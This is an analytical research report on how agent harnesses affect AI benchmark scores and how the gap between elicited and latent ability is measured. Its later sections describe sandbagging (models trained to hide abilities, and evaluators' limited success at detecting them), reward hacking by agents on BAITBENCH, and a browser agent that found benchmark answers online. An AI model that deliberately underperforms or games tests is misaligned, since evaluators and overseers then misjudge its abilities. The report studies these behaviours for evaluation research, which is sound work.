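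Luck is still unlikely to explain the largest gains. MiniMax's scores on Terminal-Bench imply that it went from 17 successes to 26 in 42 attempts. That is a gain of 21.4 points, with a standard error of about 5.6 points at the 13% rate of changed outcomes. GLM-5's gain of 36.7 points on AppWorld is even harder to attribute to selection, because that group had 90 tasks.

Some of these gains may come from fixing a poor initial harness. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B began at 19.5% on the full set of SWE-bench tasks in this study and reached only 41.5% after its revisions, far below the slightly newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Liu and Han's command-line tests. The models and task selections differ, but a gap that large suggests the initial harness limited the model's performance.

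### Self-built harnesses for unfamiliar games

Lehmann and Vahdati's study is a stricter test, because its held-out games played no part in building, revising or choosing a harness. Each model started with an almost empty code repository and used OpenCode to write a complete harness for playing ARC-AGI-3. It played five development games in that harness, studied the records and revised the code, then repeated this once, producing three versions in all. The researchers tested each version on the development games and on 20 held-out games.

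They ran this process 27 times, three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning setting. They tested three harness versions from each run on 25 games, for a total of 2,025 evaluations. After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the held-out games (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35). On the held-out games, 15 of the 27 final harnesses did better than the first version and 12 did worse.

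The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of about 6.5 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Across ten runs of one harness, the average score over the 20 games had a standard deviation of 4 points. But some of the changes were far larger. One harness for GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 29.2 to 53.6 after the model changed how it managed memory and its budget of actions. Another fell from 44.0 to 22.0 when a revision cut the cost per game from about $31 to $7.

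The models never kept the harness they already had, although the instructions allowed it. Every revision added or removed at least 84 lines of code, and the median was 449. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that a simple rule, picking whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games, would have produced an average held-out gain of 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68). Only five harnesses would have done worse than the first version, instead of 12. They thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test.

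People have built much better harnesses for some of these models than the models built themselves. Claude Opus 5 averaged 40.0 on the held-out games with its own revised harnesses. With the same reasoning setting, it reached 100 in Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and Vahdati helped design. Tycho's designers used all the public games to choose between versions, so the 100 isn't a held-out score. GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with its own harnesses, slightly below its official leaderboard score with the simple harness.

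### Overfitting, and when it doesn't matter

A gain on development tasks has several sources:

measured gain = general improvement + improvement specific to those tasks + luck

On average, only the general improvement carries over to unrelated tasks. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between the development gain and the held-out gain the "harness adaptation gap". Their development gain was 8.42 points and their held-out gain was 2.80, a gap of 5.62 points (1.78 to 9.77), so about two-thirds of the development gain didn't carry over to new games. The two sets of games had similar average scores before any revisions (26.1 and 24.5), so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

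A regression test doesn't prevent this. It can catch an edit that breaks a known task, but a search that reuses the same tasks every round will also accept some edits that passed by luck. Models are also poor at predicting what their edits will break. In Lin and colleagues' search, GPT-5.4 predicted only 11% of the tasks that stopped working, compared with 5% for random guesses, and 51% of the tasks that its edits fixed.

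There is therefore stronger evidence that automated search improves results on the tasks used for the search, and sometimes on closely related ones, than that models have a general ability to improve their own harnesses. A Self-Harness result on tasks that were not used to decide which edits to accept would be much more informative. Lehmann and Vahdati cite another study in which a system completed 39 of 40 updates while success on test tasks fell by 14.5 points. They also cite one in which gains did transfer over 20 to 40 rounds, with limits on the size of edits and acceptance rules that allowed for noise. *Evo-Bench* (2026) sets models the broader task of improving one general-purpose harness for several kinds of work.

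Fitting the harness to a single task is useful if only that task matters. Wang and colleagues gave agents 2,000 actions to play each ARC-AGI-3 game and let them revise their harness as they played. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could revise its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three conditions. The agents wrote tools to compare successive screens and keep track of routes. On one game, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100.

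Both models improved by about 80% over the fixed harness, but the stronger one gained twice as many points, 34 compared with 17. In the SWE-bench comparisons, the strongest models gained least, partly because they already solved most of the tasks. In these games, even Opus 4.8 had plenty of room to improve, and it was better able than the weaker model to use the freedom to change its harness.

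## Does a harness reveal an ability or supply one?

When GPT-5.6 Terra wrote its own tools for one ARC-AGI-3 game, its score rose from 11.8 to 100. The scores don't show whether Terra was always able to win and only needed a way to keep track of the game, or whether only Terra and its tools together can win.

People usually get credit for what they can do with ordinary means. A carpenter who has lost a saw is still able to build tables, in the everyday sense of "able". The concept of latent ability applies a version of this idea to models: a model has an ability if it succeeds once it has ordinary tools and a reason to try.

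The alternative is to credit the ability only to the whole system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the tasks an AI system can perform and how well it performs them. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and builds agents, calls long-horizon capability "a property of the full system". Official definitions of a model don't settle the matter, because they have changed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that the OECD described a model in 2022 as a representation of a system's environment and in 2024 as a core component that makes inferences. The 2024 description makes it more reasonable to credit the model itself with reasoning.

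### Success when the model tries

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, defend a version of the view that credits the model. By "model" they mean only the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one. The prompt, the sampling method and the harness are background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects a vase. Their definition is roughly this:

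A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many examples of the task when it tries.

As with L(M), failure in one harness doesn't count against the model if it would succeed in another. Here, a model "tries" a task if the best explanation for its output is that it was aiming at the task. One way to check is to see whether the output changes when the task changes but stays the same when only the wording does.

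Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would give the same answer for 24 + 34, so this is no evidence that it can add.

Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding outputs that weren't attempts before calculating the success rate. This can overstate an agent's ability, because models tend to give up on hard questions. In Xia and colleagues' tests, leaving out the runs in which GLM-4.7 gave up or submitted an unconfirmed wrong answer would raise its success rate on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 81%. Most of that rise could come from dropping questions it couldn't answer. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of examples.

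### Four kinds of help

A command line is the easiest case because it contains no information about the bug, so the model has to decide what to run and what to change. If the bug were different, the model's commands would be too. Harding and Sharadin's account attributes the ability to the model, while the system view attributes it to the agent, but the difference matters little here because almost any user can provide a command line.

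A calculator is harder to classify. A model that multiplies two long numbers with a calculator passes the input test because its request changes with the numbers, but the calculator does the multiplication. The test detects whether the model is aiming at the task, not whether it does the work. Describing the ability more precisely solves this problem. A model that solves a word problem with a calculator has shown that it can work out which calculation to do, but not that it can do long multiplication unaided.

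A hint provides information about a particular solution, and its value depends on how much searching it saves. Suppose a model proves a theorem half the time when told to use induction, but tries induction on only one attempt in ten without the hint, and never succeeds by any other method. Without the hint, it succeeds on 5% of attempts and needs 45 attempts to reach a 90% chance of at least one proof. With the hint, it needs four. If a verifier can recognize a correct proof, the hint therefore mostly saves computation, and the model has the ability given a larger compute budget. But no number of attempts can replace a hint that contains a step the model would never find.

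In the last case, a program solves the task and prompts the model to press a button. The model presses the same button whatever the task is, so it fails the input test. The test has to use the model's output, because the program's answer changes with the task. On the system view, the system has the ability, which is correct, but it would still have the ability with almost any other model.

A real benchmark came close to this. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. (The Harness Card and *Self-Harness* come from other Zhang groups.) The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates, read every page and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 with it, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

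Zhang and colleagues propose a condition that covers all four cases. Let D_claimed be the set of decisions that a benchmark is supposed to test, and D_model the set that the harness leaves to the model. The score is evidence about the model only if

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

A calculator meets this condition on a test of problem-solving and violates it on a test of arithmetic.

### Tests for task-specific help

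An evaluator can start by checking whether the harness's code and prompts contain knowledge about the task. An instruction to keep notes would help with almost any long job, whereas an instruction to look for a key behind the blue door is part of one game's solution. A general tool can also supply answers. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) documents a browser agent that found a benchmark's dataset and answers online. Evaluators therefore also need to read the records of runs.

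Another test is to use the harness on an unfamiliar kind of task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% in a known ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar environment may have been harder, so a fair test would also run the model with a generic harness in both. Still, a drop that large suggests much of the strategy came from the harness's designers.

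The evaluator can also put a much weaker model in the harness. If it does as well as the strong one, either the harness accounts for most of the performance or the task is easy for both models. Testing the same models in a second harness can distinguish these explanations. When Zhang and colleagues left retrying, checking and submitting to the models, scores on five tasks ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks weren't easy, so the original harness had masked large differences between the models.

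Removing part of a harness shows how much the score depends on that part, but not whether it supplied the solution. A coding agent fails without a command line, for example, even though the command line doesn't solve the problem for it. Removing help can also create a new obstacle. On one ComtradeBench task, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when the harness wrote the final file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write the file itself. Another task required the model to copy out 750 records at about 54 tokens each. That is about 40,000 tokens, and the output limit was 6,000 or 12,000, so no model could have passed, however good its decisions were.

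Replacing part of a harness is often more informative than removing it. For example, an evaluator could swap a specific hint for general advice of the same length, or a purpose-built solver for an ordinary programming language.

### Small differences on tau-bench

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on tau-bench, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and the score depends on the final state of the company's database. The benchmark comes with four harnesses. Each combination attempted the same 15 retail tasks once:

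| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot (includes worked examples) | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act (no written reasoning) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

The largest difference between harnesses for any one model is 0.267, or four tasks. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's run with the tool-calling harness, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, so chance moved one result by half that much. No model's best and worst harnesses differed significantly. Across all three models, the best harness did better on 15 tasks and the worst did better on five. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence because the comparison uses each model's highest and lowest scores.

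ReAct did worst with every model, so the choice of harness may well have a real effect. If so, the harnesses seem to differ in how well they let the models work. Tool-calling, act and ReAct are general methods, and nothing in the study suggests that they contain solutions to the tasks. Zhang and colleagues would treat these scores as evidence only about the combination of model and harness. That is sensible for a ranking, but a legitimate success in any of the harnesses still shows something the model can do with general help.

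The few-shot harness is more suspect. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that this harness loads examples that overlap with tau-bench's test set, and excluded it from the analysis. A model could then succeed by copying the answer to a task it was supposed to solve. But the overlapping file covers airline tasks, and this study used retail ones. And the difference of 0.267 comes from the tool-calling and ReAct harnesses, so the overlap can't explain it.

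### From 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

In August 2026, NVIDIA reported that its agent AVO, running Claude Opus 5, had scored 100 on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and completed all 183 levels. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives the model's official score as 30.16% in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution. The two runs used different reasoning settings. AVO's result also comes from public games, but ARC Prize bases its official scores on private ones. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, which would make the result more impressive, though developers can study them while designing a harness.

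AVO gave the model each screen as a grid of text and a list of available actions, without explaining the rules or goals. AVO also included a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirected the agent when it stopped making progress. None of these is a strategy for a particular game. NVIDIA had already used the same architecture to speed up code for its graphics chips. In a seven-day run, the agent produced 40 versions of one program and beat a leading alternative by up to 10.5%. Because the design works on two such different jobs, it probably doesn't depend on built-in solutions to either.

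But NVIDIA borrowed parts of the game interface from VISTA, another ARC-AGI-3 harness, and reports no result on private games. It also didn't test AVO with a weak model or with any part removed. Strands Agents, which reports 99.95% with Opus 5 in its own harness, lists its public code as a key difference from AVO. Outsiders would need AVO's code to check whether it contains knowledge about the games.

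Tests with OpenAI's models provide cleaner evidence. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction tripled Sol's score and cut its output tokens to about a sixth, though neither change gave the model any information about the games.

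The result also holds on private games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score is 62.7% in the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. With retained reasoning and compaction, its best score is 99.9%. The standard harness evidently prevented Astra from using much of an ability it already had.

The same explanation probably accounts for much of Opus 5's gain, since VISTA also completed all 183 levels with that model. A good result on the private games would make this much more certain, because good scores on the public games can come from human knowledge built into a harness. ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could into a "Human Intelligence Harness", which its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists at 95.3%.

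### Which help should count?

ARC Prize now reports scores from both of its harnesses because they have different purposes. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the other measures what a model can do with its developer's own context management. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% from the second harness with Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, still far ahead of Sol.

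Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison should test each model under its best conditions. Their requirement that the model be trying rules out a harness that contains the answers. But as the calculator example shows, it doesn't rule out every tool that does the task for the model. A comparison therefore also needs explicit limits on tools and hints.

Comparing a model with people requires different limits on the harness. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats a model's score with these tools as the joint performance of the model and the tools. But the testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so a harness that keeps the model's reasoning between moves seems closer to the human test than one that discards it.

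A forecast of risk, by contrast, should count hints from textbooks and specialized software if a realistic misuser could obtain them. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what its users can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that couldn't create it on its own. To decide on release, the evaluator also needs to know how much the new model adds to the danger. If a public program already does the dangerous work and the model only runs it, withholding the model won't reduce the danger. Comparing the new model with the best one already available, in the same harness, would show how much it adds.

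A harness can also stop a model from using an ability. Suppose a content filter blocks every harmful answer. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general ability to give such answers but can't use it in that product. A customer who asks whether the product is safe can rely on the filter, but an evaluator worried about stolen weights has to consider what the model can do without it.

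## How can the gap between elicited and latent ability be measured?

Researchers can't observe latent ability, L(M), directly. If B₀ is the score in the baseline harness and B* is the best score anyone has found, then

L(M) − B₀ ≥ B* − B₀

The difference on the right is therefore a lower bound on the elicitation gap, provided both scores are accurate and the agent didn't cheat.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, report scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses. The model solved about 33% of the tasks with their own simple harness, which had a Bash shell, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. It solved 62.2% with the best public harness known to use the same model, so the gap between elicited and latent ability was at least 29 points for the simple harness. Top harnesses often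 contain prior knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing tests. Whether all 29 points count as latent ability depends on how much of that help the definition permits.

A small difference between scores with weak and strong elicitation may only mean that developers have put little effort into elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that SWE-bench Verified scores in January 2026 would be 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation, but that scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, would be 55% and 66%. They think the Cybench scores are closer together because developers had put far less effort into harnesses for it.

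The gap measured on one model is also a poor predictor of the gap on the next. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, beat the weak-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified by 20 points with mini-SWE-agent. It scored only two points higher in another harness, compared with a forecast difference of 33 points. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasting method ignored recent gains from using more computation at test time.

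### The best of many harnesses

Trying more harnesses raises the lower bound, but it also gives luck more chances. Suppose ten harnesses all have a true score of 60%, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about

60 + 1.54 × 3 = 64.6%

The researcher will seem to have found 4.6 points of latent ability by choosing among identical harnesses. The inflation would be 1.7 points with two harnesses and 6.7 with fifty.

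If the harnesses really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true scores and σ the standard error of each measurement. With normal distributions, the share of the lead that should survive a retest is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose the harnesses' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement noise does too. The best of ten harnesses will then beat the average by about 6.5 points, but only half of that lead will remain when it is retested on new tasks. This overestimate is somewhat smaller if every harness attempts the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks then raises all the scores together.

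Testing the winner once on held-out tasks removes this inflation. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) compares two automated search methods on five benchmarks, and every selected harness had a lower pass rate on held-out tasks than on the tasks used for the search. The held-out tasks may have been harder on some benchmarks, but that would happen on all five by chance only about 3% of the time. In *EMHO* (2026), which applies harness search to agents that navigate and handle objects, later versions sometimes kept improving on the search tasks while their held-out scores levelled off or fell. A researcher who uses held-out scores to choose a version therefore needs a third set of tasks for the final measurement.

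A confidence interval doesn't always show whether a difference between harnesses is real. For each model, Starace calculated the difference between the best and worst of three harnesses on GAIA, then resampled the questions 5,000 times to get an interval. For GPT-5.5 on the harder questions, the difference was six points and the interval narrowly excluded zero. But the best score minus the worst can't be negative, so nearly all the resampled differences would be above zero even if the harnesses were equally good. A better test would choose the two harnesses on one set of questions and compare them on another.

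### More attempts and bigger budgets

Another approach is to keep the harness and give the model more attempts. Using pass@k to estimate latent ability assumes that one success in k attempts shows the ability is there. This assumption fails if the model can succeed by guessing. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@10 of 94%, since the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is 0.75^10, or about 6%. Coding tasks with weak tests have a similar problem, because one of many bad patches may happen to pass.

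A stricter rule might require five successes in ten attempts. The random guesser would pass only 8% of questions, while a model with a 60% chance on each attempt would pass 83%. But this rule would reject a difficult proof that the model can find once in ten attempts. When successes are rare, reading the successful answers is a better way to tell whether they were lucky.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) uses repeated attempts to separate two effects of a better harness, which it calls elicitation and expansion. Elicitation makes the agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve, while expansion brings new tasks within reach. By this report's definitions, both raise elicited ability. The paper finds that an optimized harness can outperform stronger interventions at pass@1 but fall behind them when each gets more attempts.

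Which of two harnesses scores higher can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose the baseline agent has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while a new harness always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the new harness solves 40% of the tasks and the baseline solves 20%. With ten attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, the new harness still solves 40%, but the baseline solves 89%. Neither harness is better in general, so anyone making a claim about latent ability has to state how many attempts the model gets and how it chooses among its answers.

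Researchers can also raise the token budget and see whether the score levels off. Suppose an agent scores 40%, 50% and 55% as the budget doubles twice. The gains are 10 points and then 5, and if each further doubling adds half as much as the one before, the score will approach 60%. But if the third score were 57%, the gains would be 10 and 7, and the same method would predict a limit of 73%. A two-point error in one score moves the estimate by 13 points, so this method is useful only with precise scores over a wide range of budgets.

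A curve can also level off for reasons unrelated to ability. Fulcrum's agents often stopped with much of their budget left, so testing them with a higher limit would have understated what they could do with a handoff or compaction. METR found that quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its score, which suggests that tokens weren't the main constraint in that harness. Another harness might have made better use of the extra tokens.

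### Later harnesses on an old model

The most direct way to check an old estimate is to run the same model again after people have built better harnesses. If H₀ is the best harness available at release and H₁ is a later one, then B(M, H₁) − B(M, H₀) is the part of the gap that the original testers missed. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled.

This comparison is possible only if the old model is still available and the old harness can be reproduced. The compute budget should also stay the same, or the difference will include the effect of extra computation. Answers published after the model's training can't be in its weights, but they can still reach it through web search or the designers of the new harness. Harness builders mostly work on current models, so nobody may ever find the best harness for an old one.

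The result also comes too late to change the decision to release that model, but it could help with later decisions. A developer that repeatedly found it had underestimated its old models by ten points would have good reason to suspect it had underestimated the new one too, though the Gemini 3 Pro result shows that such margins can shrink quickly.

### Separating model ability from harness ability

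Public leaderboards contain results for many models and harnesses, but most possible combinations are missing. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fill in the missing results with item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into a model part θ_m and a harness part θ_h. If task j has difficulty β_j, the chance of success is

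P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_m + θ_h − β_j)))

The abilities are measured in logits, a logarithmic scale. A harness that is better by 1 logit raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. An improvement can therefore have the same size in logits for a strong model and a weak one, even though the strong model gains fewer percentage points.

Ge and colleagues tested the method on combinations of model and harness that they had left out of the data. On SWE-bench Verified, it ranked a success above a failure about 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a baseline that used only how often other agents had solved each task. The method works only if the data include both the model and the harness in other combinations.

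Adding the two parts assumes that a harness helps every model equally on this scale. Ge and colleagues found that this assumption works well for current data, but warn that it may fail as developers train more models alongside specialized harnesses.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tests this assumption by adding a third part for each particular pairing of model and harness. The study covers 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 143 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and reports how much of the variation in ability comes from each part:

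| Data | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The top row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness. If a model and a harness appear only together, no method can separate their effects on the score. The overlapping runs avoid this problem because every model has at least two harnesses and every harness has at least two models. But only 35 runs qualify, and the 95% interval for the harness's share is 2% to 39%.

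The pairing effect is statistically clear on both benchmarks, so a score isn't just the sum of a model effect and a harness effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result among the overlapping runs, 53%, in an agent by the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% in that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. Some of the apparent pairing effect is noise or a difference between versions, because repeated runs with the same labels also varied more than Bulut's measurement error allowed.

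The gap can be large even when the harness accounts for a small share of the variance. On Terminal-Bench, the harness accounts for only 8% of the variance, but a harness one standard deviation above average would raise a 50% chance of success to about 62%. The share is small because the leaderboard includes very weak and very strong models. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an earlier comparison, largely because their three models were similar.

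Information about the harness did little to improve predictions for new combinations of model and harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut's method was off by 7.4 points on average, while averaging the same model's other runs was off by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut's method was off by 4.1 points and averaging the other runs by 4.9. Developers also choose which models to put in which harnesses, so none of these estimates shows how a harness would affect a randomly chosen model.

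Bad data can greatly distort the results. One file marked every task as failed for a Gemini 3 Pro run whose reported score was 69.6%. Including this file and one other faulty file would have made the pairing variance more than five times as large.

I would use these methods to find promising combinations to test. They can estimate how far a baseline falls below the best harness on the leaderboard, but not how far it falls below harnesses that nobody has built.

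### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of five points may be trivial on one benchmark and impressive on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a common unit, the amount of extra training computation that would have produced the same gain. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches score p* with an enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need computation C′ to reach p*, then

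compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance as much as increasing training computation more than 5 times would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20 times. For example, an agent built on GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used ten times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5, so the agent's improvement was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. The agent also used about 80 times as much computation to answer each question.

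These figures come from published results, and many are only lower bounds based on the nearest larger model with a known score. They vary greatly between tasks. Toolformer, a small model with tools such as a calculator and a search engine, answered questions about facts, arithmetic and dates better than a GPT-3 model trained with 20 times as much computation. Its translation tool didn't produce a significant gain. Davidson and colleagues include methods that fine-tune the model, as Toolformer does, so not all of these gains come from a harness.

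The measure works badly for the most interesting harnesses. If a bare model can't synthesize a chemical because it has no access to laboratory equipment, no amount of extra training would let it match an agent with that equipment, so the ratio has no meaningful value. Even when the ratio is meaningful, it measures the benefit of one enhancement and doesn't measure how much ability remains to be found.

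### Abilities hidden on purpose

None of these estimates can be checked against the true latent ability of an ordinary model. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability that they know a model has, and then testing whether an elicitation method recovers it. If "locked" is the score with the ability hidden, "unlocked" the score with it available, and "elicited" the score after applying the method, then

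share recovered = (elicited − locked) / (unlocked − locked)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% when unlocked and 50% after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered 75% of the gap. This share can exceed 100% if the method also teaches the model something new. It is very sensitive to noise when the gap is small. A three-point error in the elicited score changes the share by 7.5 percentage points if the gap is 40 points, but by 30 if the gap is 10.

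In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid models' abilities in coding, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and general knowledge. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the resulting score isn't B(M, H) for the original model. But if fine-tuning on a handful of examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already, because so few examples can't teach much.

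For tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because a single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject also unlocked others, sometimes even those with different passwords. Examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left the score far below the unlocked level, however many the researchers used. An evaluator who can't write good solutions may therefore miss an ability that exceeds their own.

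Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognize correct answers. It recovered most of the ability in coding and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics because the locked models imitated Pythia-1B, a weak model that almost never produced a correct solution for the training to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on locked models, using multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study, though only fine-tuning worked for code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal calculations, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning. They also tested a harder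 lock called circuit-breaking, which diverts the model's internal activity each time it processes a token.

Le and colleagues revisited the result for steering. They compared the model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, and found a direction v that separated the two. Where ordinary steering adds an amount along v, their method sets the amount to t*, the value from the honest runs. If h is the model's internal state at some layer, the change is

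h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

This removes the current component along v and inserts the honest one, without adding any information about the question. The results depended on how the researchers had hidden the ability:

| How the ability was hidden | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Instruction to answer wrongly (five models) | 24% to 100% |
| Password lock (eleven models) | 94% to 101% |
| Password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game* | 99% and 94% (two Mistral models), 44% (Gemma-2-9B) |
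| Reinforcement learning to fail when the prompt looks like a test | 95% to 101% |
| Circuit-breaking | None |

In one password-locked model, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the adjustment was about 60% of the way to t*, and then rose abruptly. So if increasing the elicitation effort produces no gain, the evaluator can't assume that increasing it further would also fail. The method also needs a few examples of the model performing honestly, which an evaluator may not have if the model always underperforms in tests.

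*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports similar results from changing a single layer. The method recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs with locks other than circuit-breaking, with a median recovery of 96%. With circuit-breaking, recovery was only 2%.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test more realistic by not telling the evaluators which models had hidden abilities. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, and a second team had to identify which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. The second team classified only two of the five correctly, even after it was allowed to train the models.

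Elicitation worked much better than detection. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it also improved some ordinary models, so a jump in score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Demonstrations of tasks on which the models weren't underperforming didn't help. This fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training on a subject outside the lock did little to remove it.

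These experiments are good tests of elicitation methods, but the share of ability recovered may differ for abilities that nobody deliberately hid. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock can be a simple rule that later training easily undoes. In a small test with simple functions, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes locks planted by developers from underperformance that a model initiates because of what it learned in training. All the experiments described above use planted locks.

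They also don't measure what a better harness would add. A password reveals an ability that the right prompt could have elicited, whereas tools and context management can let a model do things that no prompt alone would. A closer test for harnesses would be to give an independent team a model known to score highly with a particular harness, keep that harness secret, and measure how close the team gets to that score in a fixed amount of time.

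### Scores that are too high

An inflated best score makes the gap look larger than it is. Suppose a model can really solve half the tasks on a benchmark, and a new harness gives it web access that exposes the answers to 10% of them. If the model copies every exposed answer, its score will be

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%

The harness seems to have elicited five extra points of ability, but the model is no better at the tasks. If the baseline harness has the same leak, both scores rise and the gap may look about right, or even too small.

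Agents can also inflate a score without finding the answers online. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three machine-learning tasks in which agents try to improve a public test score. Each task has a shortcut that works on the public test but fails on a hidden one. In one task, the value to predict depends partly on which user a row of data belongs to. The same users appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up each user's average instead of finding a general pattern. This doesn't work on the hidden test because its users are new.

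Judge models classified 57.1% of runs across seven agents as reward hacking, meaning raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often didn't engage with the task, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the task scored by accuracy, accuracy fell by a median of 25 percentage points from the public test to the hidden one in runs classified as hacking, and by 0.5 points in the others. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this difference isn't independent evidence that their classifications were correct.

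Telling the agents not to use such shortcuts reduced the rate by only 6.2 points. Changing the harness had no statistically significant effect on either model tested in matched runs. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% in Codex to 58.0% in OpenCode, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% in Claude Code to 67.0%.

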